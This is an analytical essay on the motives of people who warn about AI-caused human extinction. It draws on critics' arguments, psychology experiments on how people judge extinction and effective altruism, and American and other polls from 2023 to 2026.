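Critics in AI ethics, a field that studies the harms AI already does, also have a simpler explanation. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports their argument that extinction worries elites because it is the one harm from AI that would reach them. Discrimination by algorithms falls mostly on minorities, so comfortable people can ignore it. This could well be true of some wealthy supporters, but it does not easily explain the protesters who had lost work to AI or expected to, or the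 volunteers from ordinary jobs who joined in 2026.

Some critics fear what supporters might do for such a large goal. Anissimov once said his side would do "whatever it takes, within reason" to get a good Singularity. The New Atlantis compared this to Marx's communism and predicted that "within reason" would soon mean "by any means necessary". Torres similarly asks what longtermists would rule out to reach paradise. Brennan went through the conduct Torres objects to and found activities that all movements engage in, such as fundraising, advising governments and coaching people to speak to journalists. Torres also objects to Yudkowsky's support for a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries building dangerous AI, even if they have nuclear weapons. Brennan replies that states have weighed such risks since 1945, and that the moratorium Torres wants would also need enforcing.

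### Who gains from the warnings?

The most common cynical explanation is that warnings of extinction are advertising, because a company that says its product might end the world implies that the product is extremely powerful. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) found critics making this charge against Elon Musk in particular, who kept developing AI after warning about it. The survey replies that Musk donated to safety research two years before anyone made the argument. This is a weak defence, because he could have had the motive before any critic noticed it.

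A better defence is that warnings may attract investors, but they also invite regulation, alarm customers and give campaigners something to quote. Promises are a safer way to raise money. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* mocks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for pricing utopia at seven trillion dollars, and the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations were ready to use investment, executive power and regulatory inaction to push American firms ahead in the race to AGI. These are good reasons to suspect self-interest in people who announce that AGI is near and must be American, but weaker reasons to suspect it in people who say that nobody should build it.

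Company leaders are also a small part of the movement. Hunger strikers have no product to sell, and employees who call for a slowdown may be acting against their own interests. For most supporters, the possible rewards are grants, jobs, friends and reputation. The best study of these rewards is about how the field recruits and keeps its people.

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, who began the work at Princeton, asked in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* how the AI-safety community sustains itself. They treat it as an "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where it does this:

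- **Web forums and career advice**, where newcomers meet the ideas and learn which jobs would put them into practice.
- **Forecasting**, where members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
- **Research papers**, which turn the concern into technical problems.
- **Prize competitions**, which pay people to work on those problems.

They open with an imaginary computer science student who wants to know whether the technology she is learning to build is ethical. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. By then the same community has shaped her reading, her friendships and her career.

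The student does nothing foolish or dishonest. She begins with a moral concern, and the community gives her a particular answer to it, colleagues who agree with that answer, and eventually a salary. If she later came to doubt that AI threatens humanity, she would have a lot to lose by saying so. Her forecasts might then stay high partly because everyone she respects has high ones. The podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* calls this a "spiral of reproduced urgency".

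Ahmed's evidence is about institutions, so it can show what pressures members face but not how far any of them gave in. A second project, which she presented at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, comes closer to individuals by looking at how people working on AI alignment do their jobs. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interview study from within the field, 17 experts answered the same questions. They most often described a takeover by a misaligned AI, but some doubted the assumptions behind that scenario and others worried more about inequality or the collapse of institutions. People under strong pressure to conform would probably have disagreed less.

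Money alone doesn't hold the community together. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave it a great deal of money through its Future Fund in 2022, but Ahmed and her colleagues found the community "still going strong" after FTX collapsed. Other funders remained, though, and researchers who had already changed careers might have had no better option.

According to the podcast's notes, much of AI safety also stems from American hostility to China, particularly the fear that China will build AGI first. That explanation fits some officials and executives but fits the protesters poorly, since several of their groups want the United States to sign a treaty with China.

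AI ethics is a community too, with its own conferences, funders and heroes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed the links between more than 6,000 papers and found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics connect mostly with others in their own field, and few cross between the two. Each side therefore learns about the other's motives largely from its own members, which may help explain why each describes the other's motives in such unflattering terms.

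### Does explaining a belief count against it?

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Even if Kurzweil expects to live for ever because he cannot bear death, he may still be right about computers. The strength of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on its steps, which anyone can examine, and not on whether he reached it through codebreaking, neural networks or a religious upbringing.

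Motives matter when a claim rests on the judgement of the person making it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some new technology is deadly, and an expert warns him that it is. If she would give that warning 80% of the time when the danger was real and 20% of the time when it wasn't, his estimate should rise to about 31% (0.08 divided by 0.26). Then he learns that her salary depends on sounding the alarm, and that she would have warned him in either case. Her warning is therefore not evidence of danger, and his estimate should return to 10%.

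Someone who learns that an expert had a motive for making a claim loses the evidence her testimony seemed to supply, but keeps whatever reasons he had before for believing it. He should not lower his probability for the claim to zero. Critics who conclude that there is no danger of extinction because the people warning about it have an interest in doing so have made this mistake.

Explaining supporters' views by their motives still has some force, because so much in this field rests on judgement. The AI-safety leaders who estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2100 were reporting informed guesses, which outsiders can't check the way they could check a proof. If their friends would think less of them for giving a lower figure, there is reason to trust their estimates less. The same is true of an executive whose shares would lose value if people became alarmed about AI.

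Critics' motives can be explained in the same way. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined their acronym while Torres was curating a series called "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century: New Names, Old Ideas". A hostile reader could say they found eugenics because they were looking for it, but that would not show they were wrong. Brennan makes a similar mistake at the end of the essay by attributing Torres's criticism to a complete rejection of technological progress, since Torres could hold that view and still be right about longtermists.

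A movement's intellectual ancestry is relevant when its supporters still rely on something their predecessors got wrong. Farman comes closest to making this argument. He notes that Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers a future in which human life goes on but never becomes posthuman, and concludes that transhumanists value a particular kind of intelligence above human beings. Because that premise is still in use, a supporter can't dismiss the objection as a criticism of Huxley, who died in 1975, but could answer that most people who fear extinction never use that part of the definition. *Whose Safety?* likewise criticizes AI companies for writing their safety frameworks around catastrophic harms without consulting the public, and that criticism is fair regardless of the history of eugenics.

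### Predictions that surveys could check

Each explanation implies something about who supports the cause and how their views should change.

| Explanation | What a survey should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| The Singularity replaces a lost religion | Supporters left a childhood faith more often than other atheists of the same age and education |
| Alienation from the body drives the hope of uploading | Supporters enjoy their present lives less than similar people do |
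| One ideology lies behind all seven groups | People who fear AI also favour transhumanism, space settlement and longtermism, and those who reject these fear it less |
| Elites fear only the harms that would reach them | Fear of extinction rises with income |
| Warnings serve the speaker's financial interest | People who sell their shares or leave the industry warn less |
| The community keeps the belief going | Members' fears track those of their friends, and fade when they move away |

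The existing surveys partly test two of these explanations. Cryonics supporters cite enjoyment more than fear as a reason, which counts against alienation, though nobody compared them with similar people outside cryonics. A single ideology also seems doubtful as an explanation for rank-and-file support, since some LessWrong readers value the work on AI but don't consider themselves longtermists. A better test would require published data on how each respondent's answers to different questions relate. If nearly all the readers who fear AI also scored high on longtermism, Gebru and Torres would have a much stronger case.

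Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is one case against the prediction about money, because he warned the public as he left. But people who leave quietly because they have stopped worrying don't make the news. A fair test would require contacting former employees of AI companies, whether or not they had spoken out, and asking what they believed before and after they left.

The community explanation is the hardest to check because people choose friends who agree with them, so finding that worried people have worried friends would prove little. Researchers could ask new forum members, when they join and every year afterwards, how dangerous they think AI is and how many friends they have in the movement. If fear usually rises before the friendships form, the arguments are probably the main thing persuading people. If the friendships usually come first, Ahmed's imaginary student is closer to the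 typical case.

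## Experiments on how people judge extinction and transhumanist goals

Researchers have tested several of these motives, but only three of the studies below included committed supporters. One included 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk, and the other two included 226 and 119 effective altruists. The rest of the evidence is mainly about how the public reacts.

### Is losing everyone much worse than losing most people?

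The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank peace best and the war that kills everyone worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the war that kills 99%, or between the two wars. He expected most people to choose the first, but he thought the second was greater because killing the last 1% would also end humanity's future.

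Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of this question to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and the 99% with 80%, to make recovery seem more plausible. With 8 billion people alive, the catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill 1.6 billion more. Someone who counts only deaths should therefore think losing the first 80% is four times as bad as losing the remaining 20%. Someone who also counts future people should think losing the remaining 20% is worse, since Bostrom's conservative estimate of humanity's potential is 10 million billion lives. Schubert and colleagues say that people who judge the loss of the remaining 20% to be worse find extinction "uniquely bad".

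The participants were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students, each randomly assigned one version of the question. The figures are the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | not asked |
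| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants will have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

As Parfit predicted, most people did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad. The researchers think respondents focus on the victims, which would explain why more of them judged extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras or when people were sterilised rather than killed. In the American sample, though, the effect of sterilisation was small enough to be due to chance.

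Respondents also seem to overlook the future unless someone mentions it. Reminding them of it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, and asking them to imagine a happy future without war, crime or depression more than tripled that share. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, respondents expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse.

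Schubert and colleagues asked only people who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order to make the comparison, which excluded a third of the students who got the basic question. This could have distorted the results if the excluded people differed between versions. But the share still rises from 19% with the basic question to 67% with the happy future when everyone in the British sample is counted. A more serious limit is that the reminder nearly told people which consideration the researchers had in mind, and some may have answered accordingly.

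The researchers also recruited supporters through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, and kept only those who named existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who got the basic question and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about two thirds to 96%, but even two thirds is far above the share among the public.

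This is the most direct experimental evidence on supporters' motives. It suggests that these people were not motivated only by fear of their own deaths, since a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity would probably kill them too. Concern only for people now alive doesn't explain their answer either, so their answer is some evidence that longtermism mattered to them.

But effective altruists are familiar with Parfit's comparison and Bostrom's numbers, and some respondents may have learned the answer after they joined the movement. The results also came out four years before PauseAI began, so they can't show how today's marchers would answer.

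### A bad outcome that ranks sixth

Schubert and colleagues repeated their experiment in several samples, while later work has asked related questions. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues ran four studies in the United States and one in China. About two thirds of the Americans they asked said extinction within a century would be bad, about 7% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The 143 Chinese respondents answered much the same way. The loss of all human progress was among the most strongly endorsed reasons for thinking extinction bad. A person can mind that loss without caring much about people not yet born, so finding extinction uniquely bad doesn't make someone a longtermist.

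Of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Their typical answer to how much of the world's income should go to preventing extinction was 11%, which is more than ten trillion dollars a year. Yet when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. People readily call something the top priority when they aren't asked to weigh it against other issues.

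The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% before preventing it became the top priority. Coleman and colleagues tried to change such priorities in two experiments:

- **A smaller disaster for comparison.** They asked half of 1,000 Americans to consider first a risk that would kill a city of one million people. This lowered the chance of extinction that they thought would make it the top priority, from 20% to 9.5%. But they gave extinction hardly more weight against the other issues: 0.64 instead of 0.54, on a scale from −3 to +3.
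- **Training in expected value.** Some of another 568 Americans spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the size of an outcome by its probability. Most did well on the practice problems. Their priorities were the same as those of untrained people, and their typical estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5% instead of 12%.

The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. But on the same scale, the comparison group in the first experiment scored 0.54 and the untrained people in the second scored −0.68, although the studies were only two months apart and used the same competing issues. That gap is about twelve times the effect of the city question. It may come from differences in the recruits or in the questions they answered just beforehand. In either case, a single score would be a poor measure of anyone's settled view.

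Paul Crowley and Nick Beckstead used expected-value reasoning to defend giving to existential-risk charities in their exchange with Holden Karnofsky. In an experiment, fifteen minutes of this reasoning did not persuade strangers. Supporters have usually read a great deal more, and by choice, so the experiment doesn't show that the argument had no effect on them.

### Who likes effective altruism at first sight?

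In *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, a review of research on giving, Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021) noted that the best charities are hundreds of times more effective than typical ones, yet few donors make effectiveness a priority. Caviola and Schubert later ran ten surveys with David Althaus and Joshua Lewis to find out what distinguishes people who are immediately drawn to effective altruism.

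They found two traits. "Expansive altruism" is willingness to give up money or time for others, including people far away whom the giver will never meet. "Effectiveness-focus" is willingness to choose whatever does the most good, even when that means turning away someone in need. They measured each trait with six statements, which people rated from 1 to 7. The two traits were only weakly correlated, at 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

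| Average score on both scales | 534 Americans online | 96 New York University students | 226 effective altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 49% | 39% | 95% |
| 5 or more | 14% | 6% | 81% |
| 6 or more | 3% | 2% | 33% |

Judging by the averages and the spread of scores, roughly three in ten Americans would score at least 5 on each scale. If the traits were unrelated, about 9% would do so on both (0.3 × 0.3). In fact 14% did, so the two traits have a slight tendency to go together.

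The effective altruists who put existential risk or longtermism first scored higher on expansive altruism than those who put global poverty first, 5.9 to 5.3. One of the six statements used to measure it is about the well-being of people who will live thousands of years from now, so the gap may not mean that extinction attracts the most altruistic members. If longtermists rated that statement 3 points higher and the other five the same, their average would be 0.5 higher, nearly the whole difference.

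A teaching assistant at Stanford later gave the same questions to 27 first-year students in a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". They scored about the same as other Americans, and only one averaged above 5 on both scales. Students choose courses for many reasons, but people can evidently be interested in extinction without sharing effective altruists' moral outlook.

The researchers built the scales from the statements that best predicted interest in effective altruism, so the scales may overstate how well these traits predict it in general. Getting involved in the movement may also strengthen the traits. One reader of the results, already involved, agreed with the statements but wasn't sure he or she would have agreed before.

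The same surveys show that expressing an attitude may take little commitment. After reading a summary of effective altruism, 48% of 259 Americans said they were open to changing careers, but only 24% were interested in signing up for a newsletter.

The preprint *Mapping the Moral Architecture of Effective and Extraordinary Altruism* compared 119 effective altruists with ordinary people and with "extraordinary altruists", who have made unusual sacrifices for strangers. Both groups of altruists cared about a wider circle of beings than ordinary people did. The effective altruists were also more willing than either of the other groups to accept harming some people for the greater good. This finding gives some support to critics who ask what longtermists would rule out in pursuit of their goals. However, the study relied on questionnaires, and most effective altruists will never have to act on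 their answers.

### Uploading and enhancement

Few people have a settled opinion about copying a mind into a computer, so researchers usually give them a story. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) had 1,007 people read a story adapted from Yudkowsky's work, in which a scientist injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his brain cells one by one and copy them to a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

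Participants rated the morality of the scientist's decision from 1 to 7. Those who thought the mind ends with the body gave an average of 4.58, those who were unsure gave 4.21, and those who believed in some kind of afterlife gave 3.91. People who felt strongly that their lives mattered also approved less, though the correlation was only −0.19. An earlier study by the same group found that people who were more anxious about death approved more.

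This pattern fits the idea that uploading appeals to people as a substitute for heaven, but it could also arise because believers object to uploading. Someone who believes in souls may think that the scientist killed himself and left a copy behind, while an atheist could accept uploading without longing for immortality. The weak result for mattering gives only slight support to the idea that alienation from ordinary life makes people want to upload themselves.

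The researchers hadn't specified these analyses in advance. They also measured people's beliefs without changing them, so the results can't establish causes. Participants were asked whether the scientist did right, but not whether they would do the same. Swan's finding that a third of cryonics members cited fear of death is better evidence about supporters, because those members have at least paid for a chance at revival.

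Brooks, Rehbein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be too proud of this technological terror you've constructed*, tested whether fans of science fiction and related genres are more sympathetic to transhumanism. They wrote a scale of five statements, scored from 1 to 7, about cloning to extend life, gene therapy against ageing, mind uploading, nanotechnology, and using technology to evolve humankind. They gave it to 6,840 people, including furries, who are fans of art that shows animals with human traits.

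| Group | People | Average | Men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star Wars fans | 236 | 4.77 | 5.00 | 4.48 |
| Furries | 1,507 | 4.50 | 4.52 | 4.47 |
| Anime fans | 4,770 | 4.12 | 4.24 | 3.74 |
| Texas university students | 327 | 2.89 | 3.32 | 2.78 |

The fans scored well above the students, but the university is in a particularly conservative area, and nobody asked the students whether they were fans of anything. The result fits the accounts of futurists who trace their enthusiasm to science fiction. It can't show whether the stories made people sympathetic or attracted people who already were.

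Men scored about half a point higher than others among anime fans, Star Wars fans and students, while furries showed almost no difference. Brooks and colleagues report that men scored significantly higher only among anime fans, which is misleading because there were too few Star Wars fans and students for a gap of that size to count as statistically significant.

A gap of half a point is also too small to explain why 90% of respondents to transhumanist surveys were men. Suppose a movement recruited only people who scored 6.5 or more, and drew them from equal numbers of men and others whose scores were spread like the anime fans'. About 7% of the men and 3.5% of the others would qualify, so about two thirds of the recruits would be men. Something else must explain the rest of the imbalance, such as where the organisers looked for members or how welcome women felt.

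### Which warnings move people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested some campaigners' suspicion that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with opening sentences, which warned of catastrophe, described present harms or praised AI's benefits.

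The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which stayed higher than concern about extinction. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would have supported the campaigners. But that result was borderline statistically significant and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

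In the University of Zurich's announcement, Gilardi said that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". His results support this view for people who have just read a few headlines. But many critics worry mainly about newspapers, governments and funders, which have limited space, time and money. A foundation could spend its whole AI budget on extinction risk even if people remained worried about biased algorithms.

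People's views of what AI is may affect how they respond to warnings about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, which saw AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they may not be able to control. The camps disagreed about how important AI safety is. Many of the experts were unfamiliar with particular ideas in AI safety, although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These experts are in a position to join the cause, but Field didn't test whether explaining the ideas would lead them to do so.

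In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the person picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

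The method forces people to choose, so last place doesn't mean that the extinction messages had no effect. Three sentences are also a small sample of possible messages about extinction. One message about using AI as a therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health, and unlucky wording could have lowered extinction's average in the same way. The researchers had already argued from earlier polling that campaigners should talk about everyday concerns, so the result supported a view they already held. Even the winning theme may not produce many activists, because people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

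Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction did poorly partly because people avoid thinking about death. In a footnote, they suggest that people in the AI-safety community, including themselves, are unusual because warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they offer this as a question for further research. If they are right, no test on the general public can show what draws supporters to the cause.

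A movement can also grow through messages that most people dislike. Suppose a warning about jobs makes everyone slightly more worried, while a warning about extinction bores 999 people in every thousand and leads the other one to spend her weekends volunteering for the cause. The warning about jobs would do much better in a test like this one. But one in a thousand American adults is more than 250,000 people, far more than the few hundred that marches in London have drawn.

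## What the general public thinks, and how it differs from supporters

Nobody has surveyed a representative sample of supporters, but pollsters often survey representative samples of whole countries. In autumn 2026, several asked Americans whether AI might destroy humanity. Between a third and three quarters said they were worried, depending on the question.

### The American polls of autumn 2026

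The highest figure, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026. It reports that 38% of adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaken human survival". But the statement is easy to agree with, because a person can be somewhat concerned about this possibility without expecting it to happen.

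The pollsters also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm by themselves, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. PauseAI and MIRI, by contrast, mainly warn about AI that escapes its makers' control. Perfectly obedient AI might reassure the 33%, but people could still use it to do harm, which was the greater worry for the 52%.

Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October for ABC News and the Washington Post about the risks from the growth of AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% of greater inequality. The smallest share, 33%, saw a high risk of extinction.

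In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Someone worried only about her job could give both of these answers.

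Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

Politico's respondents also chose between pausing AI development, because today's AI is "good enough", and continuing it for its benefits, and they preferred a pause by 48% to 31%. Two weeks later Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. PauseAI could therefore claim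 the support of nearly half the country or less than a third, depending on whether the question includes a milder option.

### How the wording changes the answer

Pollsters have asked about extinction in many other ways. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, on whether AI was likely to cause extinction. YouGov (2025) asked 1,112 American citizens in late June 2025 how concerned they were about it. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a mid-August poll in which 1,128 citizens could pick up to three possible causes of extinction from a list.

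Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years", without giving them a list to choose from.

| Answer | Country and date | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | US, September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | 73% |
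| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | US, September 2026 | The Express Tribune | 63% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | US, June 2025 | YouGov | 43% |
| High risk of extinction from AI | US, October 2026 | ABC News | 33% |
| Extinction from AI is likely | US voters, May–June 2026 | The Argument | 27% |
| Picked AI from a list of causes | US, August 2025 | YouGov | 16% |
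| Named AI without a list | Britain, July–August 2024 | Rethink Priorities | 9% |

One person could easily give most of these answers. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone would probably tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned and tell Politico that the risk is moderate. She might not call the risk high, and she certainly wouldn't call extinction likely. If she thought nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic were more dangerous, she wouldn't pick AI from a list either. Many people may be in roughly this position. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

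The polls in the table come from two countries and span more than two years, so some of the differences between them must be real differences of opinion. The two YouGov polls of 2025 are the best comparison, because the same firm questioned the same kind of sample less than seven weeks apart. The share worried about AI was 43% in one and 16% in the other, and opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time.

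The British figure of 9% is low partly because people had to think of AI themselves. When YouGov gave British people a list in 2023, 17% picked AI. Respondents in the 2024 study nearly always named three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two, so one would expect most causes to score higher in 2024. Climate change did, with 58% against 38%, but AI scored lower. An earlier Existential Risk Observatory study, also without a list, found that 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI.

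Rethink Priorities offers two explanations. The idea may not occur to people until someone mentions it, or they may have thought of it but feared it would look silly. If the first is right, polls with a prompt would partly measure an opinion the pollster had just created. If the second is right, they would be closer to what people believe.

Asking people to choose from a list can reverse a political difference. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans picked AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. Democrats were using up their choices on other things, since 56% of them picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Rethink Priorities suspected the same effect when voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to mention AI. When Ipsos had people rate extinction separately in October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk. The reversal is probably due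 partly to the question and partly to a change among Democrats.

### What events changed, and for whom

We can only tell whether events have changed people's minds by comparing answers to the same question. Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The 2023 figures come from two YouGov pages, both titled *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late-2024 survey with the same wording.

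| Date | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | no figure | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

YouGov took the first of these polls twelve days after the Future of Life Institute published its Pause letter, when the danger was in the news. Concern then fell by ten points in twenty months, too large a drop to be chance. The six-point rise in 2025 is less certain, because each of the smaller samples has a margin of error of about four points.

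The effect of news is clearer in Britain. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a sudden jump after six years of tracking, in the year ChatGPT became famous and AI researchers and company heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

American liberals and conservatives have moved apart since 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Conservatives may have become less worried and then more worried again in between, as the public as a whole did from 2023 to 2025.

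Other pollsters have found the same split. In August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race (WIOD, *Poll*, 2023). In Politico's poll three years later, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, against 60% of Donald Trump's. About three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told the Associated Press that AI was developing too fast.

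Liberals and conservatives lived through the same events, so events alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", which gives his supporters a reason to discount them. Conservatives may also distrust the people giving the warnings on this subject. When the research firm Engagious (2026) tested messages that quoted Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei on the danger, liberals found them fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Liberals may also have come to dislike an industry they associate with Trump, and their fear of extinction may have grown with that dislike.

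The general public's opinion of AI has changed little. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, despite the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation in between. Lange and Rozen (2026), in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, report that 73% were worried in June 2026 about the increased use of AI, only five points more than in 2023.

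### How worried people compare with supporters

In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 16% of men and 17% of women picked AI as a likely cause of extinction, but 34% of men felt positive about AI, compared with 16% of women. About nine in ten respondents to the transhumanist polls and the first LessWrong censuses were men. Fear of extinction can't explain that imbalance, because women share the fear. Enthusiasm for the technology might explain it, if it led more men than women to the places where the early supporters found each other.

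Young Americans now worry more about AI than older Americans do, and supporters are mostly young too. In October 2026, 65% of Americans under thirty said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged forty and over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that young adults have also become less excited about AI, and its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) links their wariness to jobs.

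The newest poll from abroad suggests that young people aren't naturally more fearful. The popular-science website Naked Science and the polling firm Russian Field asked 1,800 Russians between 3 and 6 November 2026 whether fears of AI slipping out of human control were justified or exaggerated. 59% thought them justified and 31% exaggerated. The share who thought them justified rose with age, from 49% of those under thirty to 68% of those over sixty. If American graduates are more worried than their grandparents because they are looking for a first job, their motive may differ from that of LessWrong readers of the same age who expect the Singularity by 2040.

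The World Transhumanist Association's members included libertarians, socialists and people who said they weren't political. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The public has been dividing by party since then, which could make such alliances harder to maintain.

In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 15% of people with family incomes below $50,000 picked AI, compared with 16% of those between $50,000 and $100,000 and 21% of those above. Critics who say that extinction is a worry of the comfortable would expect this pattern, but only 242 people were in the top group, so the difference could easily be chance.

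Concern was higher among people more familiar with AI. YouGov found in 2023 that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents. This is consistent with LessWrong, where about one respondent in seven works or studies in AI.

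More recent polls seem to contradict this, but they asked about other dangers. Chapman University surveyed 1,221 adults in April 2026 and found that 46% of those who used AI at least weekly were afraid it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of those who never used it (Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*). Frequent users may find AI useful and still think it could kill everyone, as Zack M. Davis evidently did when he used it to make his placard. The enthusiasts who used AI in 2023 may also have read more about its dangers than the much larger group who use it now.

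The public's main worries about AI involve other people, such as hacking, politics and work. In Chapman's survey, AI harming the political process ranked third among all American fears, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. The Pause letter signatories whom the MIT students interviewed had much the same concerns, as did many of the London marchers. The public's concerns are therefore closer to those of the broad alliance against AI companies than to MIRI's.

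Americans also distrust AI companies, and 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction sincerely believed it, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If both polls are right, at least about a quarter of Americans distrust the leaders but think their warnings are sincere (74 + 50 − 100 = 24). Fewer people therefore see the warnings as marketing than one might expect from how unpopular the companies are.

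### Does worry lead people to join?

The Argument's poll is the best evidence that people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction usually don't consider AI a top issue. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

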